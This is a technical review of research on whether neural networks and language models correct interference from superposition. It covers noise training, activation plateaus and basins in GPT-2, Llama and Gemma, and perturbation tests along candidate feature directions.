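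This happens because a ReLU outputs zero whenever its preactivation is negative. Noise can't switch on a neuron whose preactivation is far below zero, but it sometimes switches on one that is just below zero, which adds a false positive signal. Training therefore made the biases negative, which kept most neurons off despite the noise. It also favoured weights tuned to distinctive patterns, so neurons that responded were well above zero and noise rarely switched them off. The toy model of superposition uses negative biases against interference in much the same way, so it is plausible that networks respond similarly to noise and interference.

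Training with noise also made neurons sparser in small language models with three transformer blocks. Bricken and colleagues added noise in front of each block's neurons for 200,000 training steps and then removed it. With strong noise, 6%, 2% and 13% of neurons were active in the three blocks, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% in a model trained without noise. The neurons stayed sparse afterwards, with no significant loss of performance. The model trained without noise had only its own interference, which was evidently not enough to make it nearly as sparse.

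A network that tolerates training noise hasn't necessarily learned anything that helps with superposition. When Bricken and colleagues injected noise only deep inside a three-layer network, the network tolerated it without correcting anything, by making the weights and biases before that point so large that the noise was small compared with the activations. This doesn't work against interference, because making all the features larger increases the interference between them too.

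Noise can even cause features to share neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random initial weights sometimes give two features the same strongest neuron, and regularization or noise in the neurons can then help training preserve the overlap. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of starting with the same strongest neuron, so we should expect about 32 pairs to do so.

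Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to several features is therefore not proof of superposition, which requires non-perpendicular directions from which the features can be recovered. A researcher who used mixed neurons to measure crowding could get the causation backwards, because the noise that made a network robust might also have mixed its neurons.

Dropout is a common training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) connects it with redundant codes, in which each feature occupies several neurons and so survives the loss of one. Each neuron then responds to more features, but the network as a whole may represent fewer. When Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with dropout, the effective number of features fell by up to 50%, most sharply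 in narrow networks. They explain that redundant copies take up capacity that other features could have used. Accuracy also fell, so some of the missing features may be ones the networks failed to learn.

If dropout makes networks more tolerant of noise and also reduces superposition, a survey of existing networks could find that those with more superposition are *less* tolerant, even if interference by itself promotes tolerance. A fair test of the hypothesis therefore has to use networks trained without dropout or other added noise.

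### The direct test

Researchers could settle the question in small networks by training, without added noise, matched networks that differ in how crowded their features are, and measuring how well each one tolerates errors in its activations. The task can be a multi-step computation of the kind Bushnaq proposed, scored only on its final output.

An experiment could vary the width of the residual stream in a six-layer network with 500 features, five of which are active at a time. With 500 dimensions, every feature can have its own. With 250, 125 or 60 dimensions, random feature directions would give typical interference of about 0.14, 0.20 or 0.29. The data, depth, training procedure and number of neurons per layer should stay the same. With 2,000 neurons in each layer, every network would have room for a two-neuron clamp for each feature and 1,000 neurons left for the computation. All the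 networks would then be able to correct errors, so differences between them would reflect how much each benefits from doing so.

A narrower stream also means fewer weights. To correct for this, one could give every network a 500-dimensional stream and use a fixed projection to confine the activations to 250, 125 or 60 dimensions. The networks would then have the same number of weights, though some weights would have no effect. A better check is to produce the same interference in two ways. Five active features in 125 dimensions and ten in 250 both give typical interference of 0.20. If interference is what matters, these two networks should be about equally tolerant of noise, and both should differ from a network with more dimensions than it needs.

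Experimenters should scale the perturbations so that they shift readings by the same fraction of a present feature's reading in every network. Perturbations of equal length would make the crowded networks look fragile, because a random vector of length 1 shifts a typical reading by 0.04 in 500 dimensions but by 0.13 in 60. Scaling them this way also corrects for networks that have learned larger activations. Even then, interference leaves a crowded network with less margin, so its final output could be more fragile despite correcting more of the added error. The most informative measure is how much of that error remains after each later layer.

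If interference causes correction, this remainder should shrink faster in the crowded networks than in the roomy one. The relationship may reverse in the most crowded networks, where interference could be too strong for any clamp to correct, or the network could stop representing some features. Comparing only two widths could miss this reversal, so the experiment needs several widths, with repeated runs at each.

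This experiment doesn't seem to have been published. The studies that directly varied superposition measured robustness to attacks on the input, and their networks had only a readout after the layer with superposition. Bereska and colleagues list constraining superposition and then measuring robustness as future work. The experiment isn't yet possible in a large language model, because nobody can set the level of superposition without changing the rest of the model, but the small version would need only modest computing power.

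## Perturbing language models: flat regions around real activations

Researchers can disturb a large language model's activations and measure how much the output changes. If later layers tolerate interference, small disturbances should have little effect. Several groups have found flat regions, where the output barely changes, around the activations that real text produces. These regions appear during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain them, but it is much less clear whether interference contributes to them.

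### How the experiments work

The experimenter runs a model on a short prompt and records the residual stream vector *a* after an early layer, usually at the last token. The experimenter then replaces *a* with a slightly different vector, runs the remaining layers and compares the result with the unperturbed run.

One way to change a is to shift it by a distance α along a direction d of length 1, which gives a + αd. This usually changes the vector's length as well. A rotation avoids that. If u has length 1 and is perpendicular to a, rotating a by an angle θ towards u gives

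a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u.

At 40°, the new vector consists of 77% of the original plus a perpendicular part 64% as long as the original. At 90°, the new vector is entirely perpendicular to the original.

Experimenters measure the effect of a disturbance in two main ways. They compare the predicted probabilities of the next token with and without it, usually using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or they take the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed activations in a late layer. The KL divergence starts out flat even when the network is linear. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and a disturbance shifts the difference between their scores in proportion to its size. A disturbance a tenth as large then produces only about a hundredth of the divergence. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports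 that the KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose steeply even when the activations were disturbed just before the output step, where no layer remains that could correct the disturbance. A flat start in the KL divergence is therefore little evidence of noise correction unless a suitable comparison curve lacks it or the distances between activations show it too.

### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for flat regions in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Mendel had helped design the construction with correction layers, and the experiment tested whether a real model behaves as if it had something similar. They reasoned that a real activation contains perhaps a hundred active features out of some 20,000. A random perturbation slightly changes the readings of many features,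 so a network that suppresses small errors should remove most of the perturbation.

They took ten-token snippets of web text and rotated the activations after the first layer. For comparison, they also rotated random activations drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. The KL divergence rose immediately for random activations, but barely rose for real ones until the rotation reached about 40°. Distances in late layers showed the same contrast, so the shape of the KL divergence can't fully explain it. The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

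A 40° rotation moves an activation almost as far as the distance to an unrelated prompt's activation, yet the prediction hardly changes. Giglemiani and colleagues, who worked with the same layer, give a typical activation length of about 56 and a typical distance of about 40 between the activations of two prompts. Rotating a vector of that length by 40° moves it by 38.

Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, warned that this comparison may only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". The model never encounters random activations in training, so training has not selected for smooth responses around them. The contrast could come as much from the fragility of random activations as from any special protection of real ones.

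### The correction to the sensitive directions

The same post reported a second result more specific to superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel started from real activations and compared perturbations towards a random activation with perturbations towards another real one. Two real activations should differ in a few hundred features, so a perturbation from one towards the other concentrates the change in relatively few readings. If the network filters out small changes in each reading, this perturbation should cross the threshold at a smaller size than one towards a random activation, and it did in GPT-2.

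A few months later, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. A step from the original activation towards another one adds some of the target but also subtracts some of the original, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. They connect this effect with Jack Lindsey's earlier finding that removing a feature changes the output far more than doubling it does. To avoid subtracting the original, they built directions from the difference between two *other* activations.

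With these new directions, it made almost no difference whether the two activations were real or random. Only random directions drawn uniformly, without matching the statistics of real activations, had a clearly weaker effect. Many comparisons had used these uniform directions as their baseline. For example, the directions that sparse autoencoders find all affected the output more than uniform directions did, but some affected it less than the improved baseline did.

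Lee and Heimersheim did not repeat the original experiment exactly, since they worked with layer 6 and averaged over two million tokens. Nevertheless, in September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the post expressing less confidence in the sensitive directions, because the flawed baseline might explain most of the difference. The plateau result still holds because it compares starting points, not directions. But the post had lost its best evidence that the network responds to features in particular. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later tested this in a different way, by comparing candidate feature directions with mixtures of them.

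### Stable regions grow sharper with training

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". They kept the first prompt's context, replaced only the activation at the last token, and measured how far the last layer's activations moved from those of the first prompt.

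If all the layers were linear, this distance would grow in proportion to how far the activation moved. In a small Qwen2 model it instead stayed low, jumped somewhere in the middle and then levelled off. The model processed the mixed activation roughly like the first prompt's before the jump and like the second prompt's after it. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With randomly initialised weights, the median curve was close to a straight line. The jump in the curve became steadily sharper during training and was sharper in larger models. The untrained network has the same layers, so training must produce the flat regions.

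This rules out an explanation from architecture alone, but it fits almost every other one. Plateaus should grow during training if interference pushes networks to tolerate errors, but also if training favours solutions that survive changes to the weights, or if the model simply learns to give definite answers. The effect of size is just as ambiguous. A larger model has more dimensions, which reduces interference, but it probably also represents more features. Some larger models also have more layers (OLMo-7B has 32 and OLMo-1B has 16), but depth is unlikely to be the only reason for the effect, because Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28.

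The stable regions are far larger than the pieces of the space within which no neuron switches on or off, where a network of ReLU-like neurons is roughly linear. On the path between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone switched sign, while the output typically jumped only once. So the edge of a stable region reflects many neurons changing together, in a way that keeps the output nearly constant on both sides, rather than one neuron crossing its threshold.

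Janiak and colleagues also suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, because curves between similar prompts were nearly straight, but the regions may separate tokens more than meanings. When they sorted the pairs of prompts by steepness, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, and those with the steepest ended in different tokens. Many of the gentle pairs had nothing else in common. This early in the network, the activation at the last position still depends heavily on the token itself.

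Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B using rotations, so the exception may depend on the Gemma version or the method.

### Combinations of features without a plateau

If a network corrects its reading of each feature separately, a plateau should surround any plausible combination of features, even one that no real prompt produces. Heimersheim and Mendel predicted this for the candidate features that sparse autoencoders find, and Giglemiani and colleagues tested the prediction in GPT-2 Small.

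They encoded a real activation with a sparse autoencoder, which gave a short list of active features and their strengths. They then swapped each feature for another that is active about equally often, kept the strengths and decoded the new list into a synthetic activation. In a more elaborate version, they also chose the new features so that their directions formed roughly the same angles with the strongest feature as before.

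The regions around real activations were the flattest. They were steepest around the simple synthetic activations, and about as steep around the elaborate ones as around random activations. The autoencoder's reconstruction error contributed little to the gap between real and synthetic activations. Combining features with realistic strengths and frequencies is therefore not enough to produce a plateau like those around real activations.

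This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the network cleans up each feature regardless of the others. The autoencoder's features may not be the ones the model uses, in which case we can learn little about correction from the test. Alternatively, the network may rely on which features occur together. In the word-storage model of Prieto and colleagues, related words strengthen one another's readings. A network that uses context in this way would benefit from protecting familiar combinations of features, but not arbitrary ones.

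Perturbations *towards* synthetic activations gave a different result. Giglemiani and colleagues shifted real activations towards various targets and recorded where the distance in the last layer rose most steeply:

| Target of the shift | Average length at the steepest rise |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Elaborate synthetic activation | 21.7 |
| Simple synthetic activation | 24.8 |
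| Random activation | 26.2 |

The elaborate synthetic activations closely resemble real ones by this measure. However, every direction in the table involves subtracting the original activation, which Lee and Heimersheim identified as a problem, so the differences may have little to do with features.

Giglemiani and colleagues also noticed that the curves aren't flat before the jump. The distance in the last layer rises in a straight line, with a slope that varies from case to case. A perturbation that no layer reads or overwrites stays in the residual stream and reaches the end with its length unchanged, so plotting the final distance against the perturbation's initial size gives a straight line with a slope of 1. A network that removes errors would give a slope well below 1. The straight initial segment may therefore partly reflect noise that later layers ignore, and the slope is more informative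 about error correction than the absence of a jump.

### Where the plateaus come from

Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim looked for the mechanism in 2025, in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. They took two prompts that differ only in the last token, moved gradually from one activation to the other and recorded the result at every later layer. At each layer they computed

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

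where x is the disturbed activation and A and B are those of the two prompts. The value is 0 at the first prompt and 1 at the second.

The plateaus built up gradually, as each successive layer flattened the two ends of the curve a little more and steepened the middle. The number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

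In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called an MLP processes each token separately. To find out which of the two produces the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one at a time, replacing its output at every layer with the average over all the steps between the two prompts so that it no longer responded to the disturbance. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely.

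Plateaus don't depend on LayerNorm, the operation that rescales activations before attention and the MLP in most transformers. This rescaling is nonlinear, so it could produce plateaus by itself, but a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves. That version was made by removing LayerNorm from the ordinary model and training it further to compensate, so its MLPs could have learned to do some of what LayerNorm did.

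The MLPs contain most of the neurons and much of the network's nonlinearity, so it isn't very surprising that the plateaus need them. It is more telling that, along the path, their outputs responded little to changes in their inputs near either prompt, but strongly around the boundary. A clamp responds in the same way, and a chain of weak clamps would sharpen the curve layer by layer, as in GPT-2 Large.

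The measure also gives more direct evidence about correction than the output does. If a point starts 20% of the way from A to B and its value falls to 5% some layers later, the deviation from A has shrunk relative to the difference between the prompts, and in that sense the signal is cleaner. But the deviation in this experiment points toward another prompt, while interference is spread thinly over many directions. A network could sharpen the choice between two tokens without removing that kind of noise.

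### Basins in larger models

The most detailed map of these regions is in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), who studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated an activation through a full circle, passed every point of the circle through one or more layers and measured how far the output moved per degree of rotation. A small movement means the layers squeeze neighbouring points together relative to points elsewhere on the circle, and a large one means they spread them apart.

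Real activations lay in slow regions, and movement was fastest about 90° to either side. When the circle contained two real activations and its points were run through several layers, each activation lay in its own slow region, with a fast stretch between them. Finlayson and colleagues call the slow regions basins and the fast stretch a barrier. In their maps, the basins are packed together in one half of the sphere.

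They compared this with two kinds of synthetic activation. One kind came from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. For the other, they shuffled each coordinate among many real activations, which preserves that coordinate's values but destroys the relations between coordinates. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared one basin and had no barrier between them. The height of the barrier alone separated real pairs from synthetic ones very well:

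| Synthetic activations | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled coordinates | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic one. Guessing would score 0.5.

Unlike in GPT-2, low sensitivity in these models isn't unique to real activations. The synthetic activations were also in a slow region, and the speed around a single activation did not distinguish them from real ones. Real activations differ from synthetic ones in that the layers keep them separate from one another. Any model that has to predict different continuations for different texts needs to do this, with or without interference.

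Finlayson and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for error correction. Real activations usually grow moderately in length as they pass through a layer, but synthetic activations often shrank. A layer can shrink a vector only if the layer's output points partly against that vector, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. After more layers, the synthetic activations began to grow at nearly the same rate as real ones, and some moved into the kind of region where real activations lie. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as a mechanism, spread over many layers, that moves unnatural activations back to natural regions.

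That property would be weaker than the error correction the hypothesis needs. A shuffled activation has no correct version for the network to restore. Its growth rate can become typical even if any information it held is lost or replaced. A typical growth rate is therefore not evidence that the network has kept the features that are present and removed the false readings.

Basins affect what the model does. Finlayson and colleagues intervened on Llama's activations to make it switch from English to Chinese. It switched more reliably when they adjusted the strength of each intervention so that the activation landed in the basin for Chinese text than when they used a fixed strength.

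### Would this happen without superposition?

Lawrence Chan, who also helped design the construction with correction layers, raised the main objection to the GPT-2 results in a comment on the original post. Chan argued that two ordinary assumptions, neither involving superposition, predict all of these results. The first is that the model behaves correctly on realistic inputs, and that correct behaviour rarely depends on small details. Many slightly different prompts have the same correct answer, so the output has to stay nearly constant across their activations. This requirement doesn't apply to activations far from those of any real text. The second assumption is that the model reads information along particular directions. A random perturbation in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to each of these directions, so it barely changes what the model reads.

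The earlier example, with 20 active features in 1,000 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, supports Chan. Suppose we rotate the activation towards a random direction in two networks, one with 10,000 features sharing the space and the other with only 1,000, all perpendicular.

| Rotation | Average reading of a present feature | Features missed, crowded network | Features missed, roomy network |
|---|---|---|---|
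| 20° | 0.94 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 50° | 0.64 | 3 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 10 | 10 |

Both networks have a plateau that ends past 40°, even though no features interfere in the roomy one. If anything, the roomy network's plateau is flatter, because interference reduces the crowded network's margin. The agreement with GPT-2's 40° is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the shape of the curve is not, because thresholds and a few strong features are enough to produce it.

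The same example explains why random activations lack a plateau. In the crowded network, a random vector of the same length has no strong features. About two of the 10,000 readings exceed the threshold by chance, typically by only 0.03, and a rotation of 10° shifts readings by about 0.025. A small rotation therefore changes which features count as present.

In reply, Heimersheim agreed that the experiments can't distinguish a network with superposition from one without it, but pointed out that saying the model behaves correctly doesn't explain how it does so. Something inside the network has to make it insensitive to perturbations. A perturbation might survive to the end of the network and disappear only in the conversion to probabilities. To check this, Heimersheim perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second. The difference between real and random perturbations vanished, which suggests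 that it arises in the layers between. Heimersheim concluded that explaining the results still requires some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that theories of superposition describe. Neurons that respond only above a threshold might be enough.

The two positions are largely compatible. Chan's argument explains why training would reward a network for having plateaus, while Heimersheim's reply concerns the mechanism that produces them. Shinkle and Heimersheim later explained part of that mechanism by locating it in the MLPs. Chan's point matters more for the interference hypothesis, however. None of these experiments varies interference, so even a complete account of how MLPs create plateaus would not explain why training made them do it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a learned robustness unrelated to error correction, or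 a tendency to return activations to a lower-dimensional surface where real activations lie.

### Do the errors shrink?

A plateau shows that the model tolerates a perturbation. If the model also corrected it, the perturbation would shrink from layer to layer. Several groups have measured this directly, with mixed results.

Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, added small perturbations to the activations of six language models. They divided the size of the error by the size of the activation at each layer, and checked whether this relative error fell from one layer to the next. It fell at all 11 transitions between layers in GPT-2 Small and at 21 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In newer and larger models it fell only about half the time, at 17 of 31 transitions in Mistral-7B and 18 of 35 in Qwen3-8B. GPT-2 Small, the model in which Heimersheim and Mendel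 discovered plateaus, may therefore be unusually good at absorbing errors.

Relative error can fall even if nothing corrects the error, because the residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it. If the activation grows by 10% per layer and the error by 5%, the relative error falls by 40% over 11 layers, even though the error itself grows by 71%. A larger residual stream also doesn't help a later neuron that reads one particular feature. If what the layers add is perpendicular to that feature, the neuron's reading and its error stay the same.

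Other results differ on where in the network errors shrink, or whether they do. According to *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), disturbed activations in Llama 3.1 8B tend to return close to their original path, most reliably in the lower layers. That analysis tracked the path in a space with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so an error could also seem to vanish by moving into the omitted dimensions. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that disturbances mostly converge in shallow layers, but that they diverge markedly in deeper ones.

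Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that individual layers of Pythia models stretch perturbations more after training than before. But the directions that one layer stretches also line up less well with those that the next layer stretches, so the growth compounds less than it otherwise would. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, analyzed three large models and found that training creates a bottleneck that compresses perturbations into a small fraction of the available dimensions. A random perturbation would then lose most of its components on its way through the network and keep mainly those in the favoured dimensions.

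These findings are compatible with plateaus that sharpen during training, because a plateau is flat only relative to its surroundings. A trained layer may stretch the space around a real activation but stretch the boundary between two activations much more. Errors would then grow in absolute terms but shrink relative to the differences that determine the output, which would be enough to keep a long computation reliable.

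Whether that happens to interference depends on which differences between activations the network uses. The distance between two whole activations mixes hundreds of features, so a layer can increase it while the reading of any one feature becomes noisier. A sharper test has to compare noise with individual features, which requires at least plausible candidates for the directions along which a language model stores them.

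## Perturbing language models along feature directions

If a network has feature-specific error correction, it should respond more to a change along a single feature than to a change of the same size spread over many. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction by perturbing the activations of language models along candidate feature directions and along mixtures of two candidates. The models were slightly more sensitive to the single directions. Their experiment came closer than any earlier one to showing feature-specific error correction in a language model, but the effect is small and could arise without superposition.

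### Single directions and mixtures

A mixture of two candidates is a fairer comparison than a random direction because it contains nothing that the candidates don't. Comparing feature directions with random ones would be simpler, but the results depend heavily on how one chooses the random directions, as Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2.

Suppose that rotating an activation a towards a direction d₁ breaks the plateau at an angle α₁, meaning that a late layer's activations then move by more than some threshold. Rotating towards a perpendicular direction d₂ breaks it at α₂. A mixture of the two is

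d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂,

which also has length 1. At φ = 45°, the mixture is even. If only the size of a perturbation matters, and α₁ and α₂ are equal, the even mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as the single directions. If each direction has its own threshold, the mixture has to go further, because it contains only 71% of each.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe everything between these extremes with an exponent p. In their model, the response to a perturbation v is

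R(v) = F(w₁|f₁·v|^p + w₂|f₂·v|^p + …),

where the fᵢ are feature directions, the weights wᵢ express how sensitive the network is to each, and F turns the sum into a response. A higher p makes one large projection count for more than many small ones.

Rotating a by α towards d(φ) moves it by ‖a‖ sin α cos φ along d₁ and by ‖a‖ sin α sin φ along d₂. If d₁ and d₂ are features and all other features contribute negligibly, the plateau breaks when w₁ and w₂ times the p-th powers of these two shifts add up to a fixed value. The rotations towards d₁ and d₂ alone determine the two weights, and substituting them gives

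(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

This is the equation of a superellipse. Plotting the two terms in brackets against each other gives a circle for p = 2 and a curve that bulges towards a square as p grows. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes differences in overall sensitivity, so p depends only on how mixtures compare with single directions.

For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go further by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) in the sine of the angle. The same model predicts a factor of k^(1/2 − 1/p) for an even mixture of k directions:

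| Exponent p | 2 directions | 10 directions | 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.47 | 2.15 |
| Limit of large p | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10.0 |

If single directions break the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture of two breaks it at about 31.5° for p = 2.3, 34° for p = 3, and 45° as p goes to infinity.

### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

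With p = 2, the sum in the response model is a quadratic form, vᵀAv, where the matrix A combines all the features and their weights. A has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, so it has at most that many nonzero eigenvalues, however many features go into it. It therefore can't favour more than that number of feature directions over all others.

It can't even favour a set of perpendicular features over all their mixtures. If the network is more sensitive to some features than to others, a mixture that is mostly a sensitive feature gets a stronger response than the least sensitive feature does. If the network is equally sensitive to all of them, every mixture gets the same response as a single feature.

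The example with 10,000 random feature directions in 1,000 dimensions shows what a higher exponent changes. Let all the weights be 1, and compare the sums for a perturbation of length 1 along a feature and along a random direction:

| Exponent p | Along a feature | Along a random direction | Extra length a random perturbation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 5% |
| 2.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 10% |
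| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 142% |

With p = 2, the feature itself contributes 1 to the sum, and small projections onto the 9,999 others contribute 10. The remaining 5% advantage disappears if the directions are spread perfectly evenly. With p = 4, the other features contribute very little. With p = 2.3, they contribute four times as much as the feature itself, so a network with this exponent would separate signal from noise only weakly.

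The same example shows that the test is biased toward low exponents. The superellipse equation omits the other features, which contribute about equally to single directions and mixtures and so make the two look more alike. In this network, a true exponent of 3 would be measured as about 2.5, and one of 2.3 as about 2.05. A network with a measured exponent slightly above 2 may therefore be considerably more selective than that exponent suggests.

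### The measurements

Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 30 short snippets of web text as anchor prompts, rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured how far the activation moved at layer 40, the second-to-last layer. They took the median over the 30 prompts for each direction. They set the threshold for each pair of directions at half the largest response that the less responsive direction could produce. A single threshold for all pairs had not worked, because some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately.

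They tested three kinds of candidate features:

- **Contrastive directions** are differences between the average activations of two sets of prompts that differ in one concept. For gender, the pairs include "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions cover 14 concepts such as wealth, tense and honesty, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs, 318 had a cosine similarity below 0.1, small enough that making them perpendicular barely changed them.
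- **SAE directions** are the 33 most active directions of a sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2.
- **MELBO directions** come from an optimisation method that searches for directions with the largest effect on a later layer, without any labelled prompts. Many of them change a model's behaviour in interpretable ways.

The experiment also had three controls. One used uniformly random directions, and another used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In the strictest control, each direction was the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. Such a direction has the same form as a contrastive direction and similar statistics, but the pairs have no concept in common.

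| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture, at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

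The contrastive and SAE directions are clearly above the controls. The intervals account for the 318 contrastive pairs reusing the same 33 directions.

The MELBO result is weaker. Its interval nearly reaches 2 and overlaps with those of all the controls. MELBO also selects directions for their large effect. If the response has several separate peaks, directions at those peaks necessarily have a larger effect than the mixtures close to them, so an exponent above 2 would result partly from how MELBO chooses directions.

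Random directions should give an exponent near 2 whether or not the network protects features. A random direction and a mixture of two random directions both contain a little of every feature, so the network should respond to them in the same way.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also took 40 of the contrastive pairs and gradually rotated both directions towards random ones. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0, so the higher exponent depends on the particular directions and isn't a general property of the layer.

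The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. In Gemma, it held under changes to the layers, the threshold, the distance measure, the token position and the source of the anchor prompts, which included Chinese text and code. Across these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. The SAE result comes only from Gemma.

### An apparent conflict over sparse autoencoders

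An earlier post from the same project, *Finding features in transformers contrastive directions*, was less favourable to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It compared how far activations could rotate towards single directions, rather than mixtures, before leaving the plateau. In three models, contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than random ones, for instance when the experimenters rotated the activations of English prompts towards Mandarin. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, which the post treats as evidence against the idea that SAEs find the features a model computes with.

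The two results can both be right, because the exponent doesn't measure overall sensitivity. A push along an SAE direction may have to be large to have an effect, but still smaller than a push along a mixture of that direction with other SAE directions. In the example with 10,000 features, an exponent of 2.3 gives a feature only a 10% advantage over a random direction, which would be hard to see in curves that vary a lot between prompts.

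But an exponent of 2.4 would not make the break come so much earlier for contrastive directions, so the gap needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that the experimenters rotated English activations towards the average activation of real Mandarin text, so the path leads from one kind of realistic activation to another, and the model has to respond differently to the two. The June experiment avoids this particular match between prompt and direction by using unrelated anchor prompts.

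### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also applied the test to a version of Vaintrob's denoising network. It has 1,024 neurons and four, eight or 16 times as many features. Along true feature directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. In the network with 8,192 features, perturbations broke the plateau at lengths between 4.1 and 4.3 along two single features, at 4.7 along an even mixture of the two, and at 5.9 along random directions.

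Rotating the directions away from the true features again lowered the exponent towards 2. At a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true features, the exponent was only 2.3 to 2.6. If the contrastive directions in Gemma are similarly impure, the exponent for its true features could be well above 2.3. The paper therefore describes its measurements as a probable lower bound. The bias from the neglected features also lowers the measured exponent.

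The comparison supports the method more than any particular number for language models. In this version of the network, the weights between inputs and neurons are chosen at random from −1, 0 and 1, not learned by gradient descent. The experimenters tuned only how many of these weights are zero, the strength of the input and the scale of the output. The activation function, tanh(x)³, suppresses small values by design. Changing the function or adding layers could change how quickly impurity lowers the exponent.

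The exponent was highest in the most crowded version, with 16 features per neuron. We would expect this if crowding made correction more selective, but it is not evidence that interference causes networks to learn such correction, because this network was built almost entirely without training. The proportion of zero weights also differed between the three versions.

### How much can an exponent of 2.3 tell us?

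Interference is spread over many features, whereas the experiment mixes only two, each at 71% strength. Such a mixture can be a meaningful signal, which a correction mechanism would not be expected to remove. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed Gemma along a mixture of poverty and female gender, it continued "The other day I met someone who" with a story about a homeless woman.

The test therefore relies on the response model to extrapolate from two features to hundreds. Mixtures of ten or more directions would check this extrapolation directly. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of ten should need a 16% larger push, which would also be easier to measure than the 5% for a mixture of two. *Finding features in transformers contrastive directions* similarly asks whether error correction predicts how the response changes with the number of perturbed features.

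The exponent can also exceed 2 in a network whose later layers are purely linear. The experimenters make d₁ and d₂ perpendicular at layer 2, but their effects at layer 40 may not be. If the effects partly cancel, a mixture needs a larger push. For additive perturbations, a cosine of −0.09 between the two effects is enough to produce a curve within 1% of a superellipse with exponent 2.3. The experiment's fits typically have errors of up to 2%, so their quality doesn't rule out this explanation.

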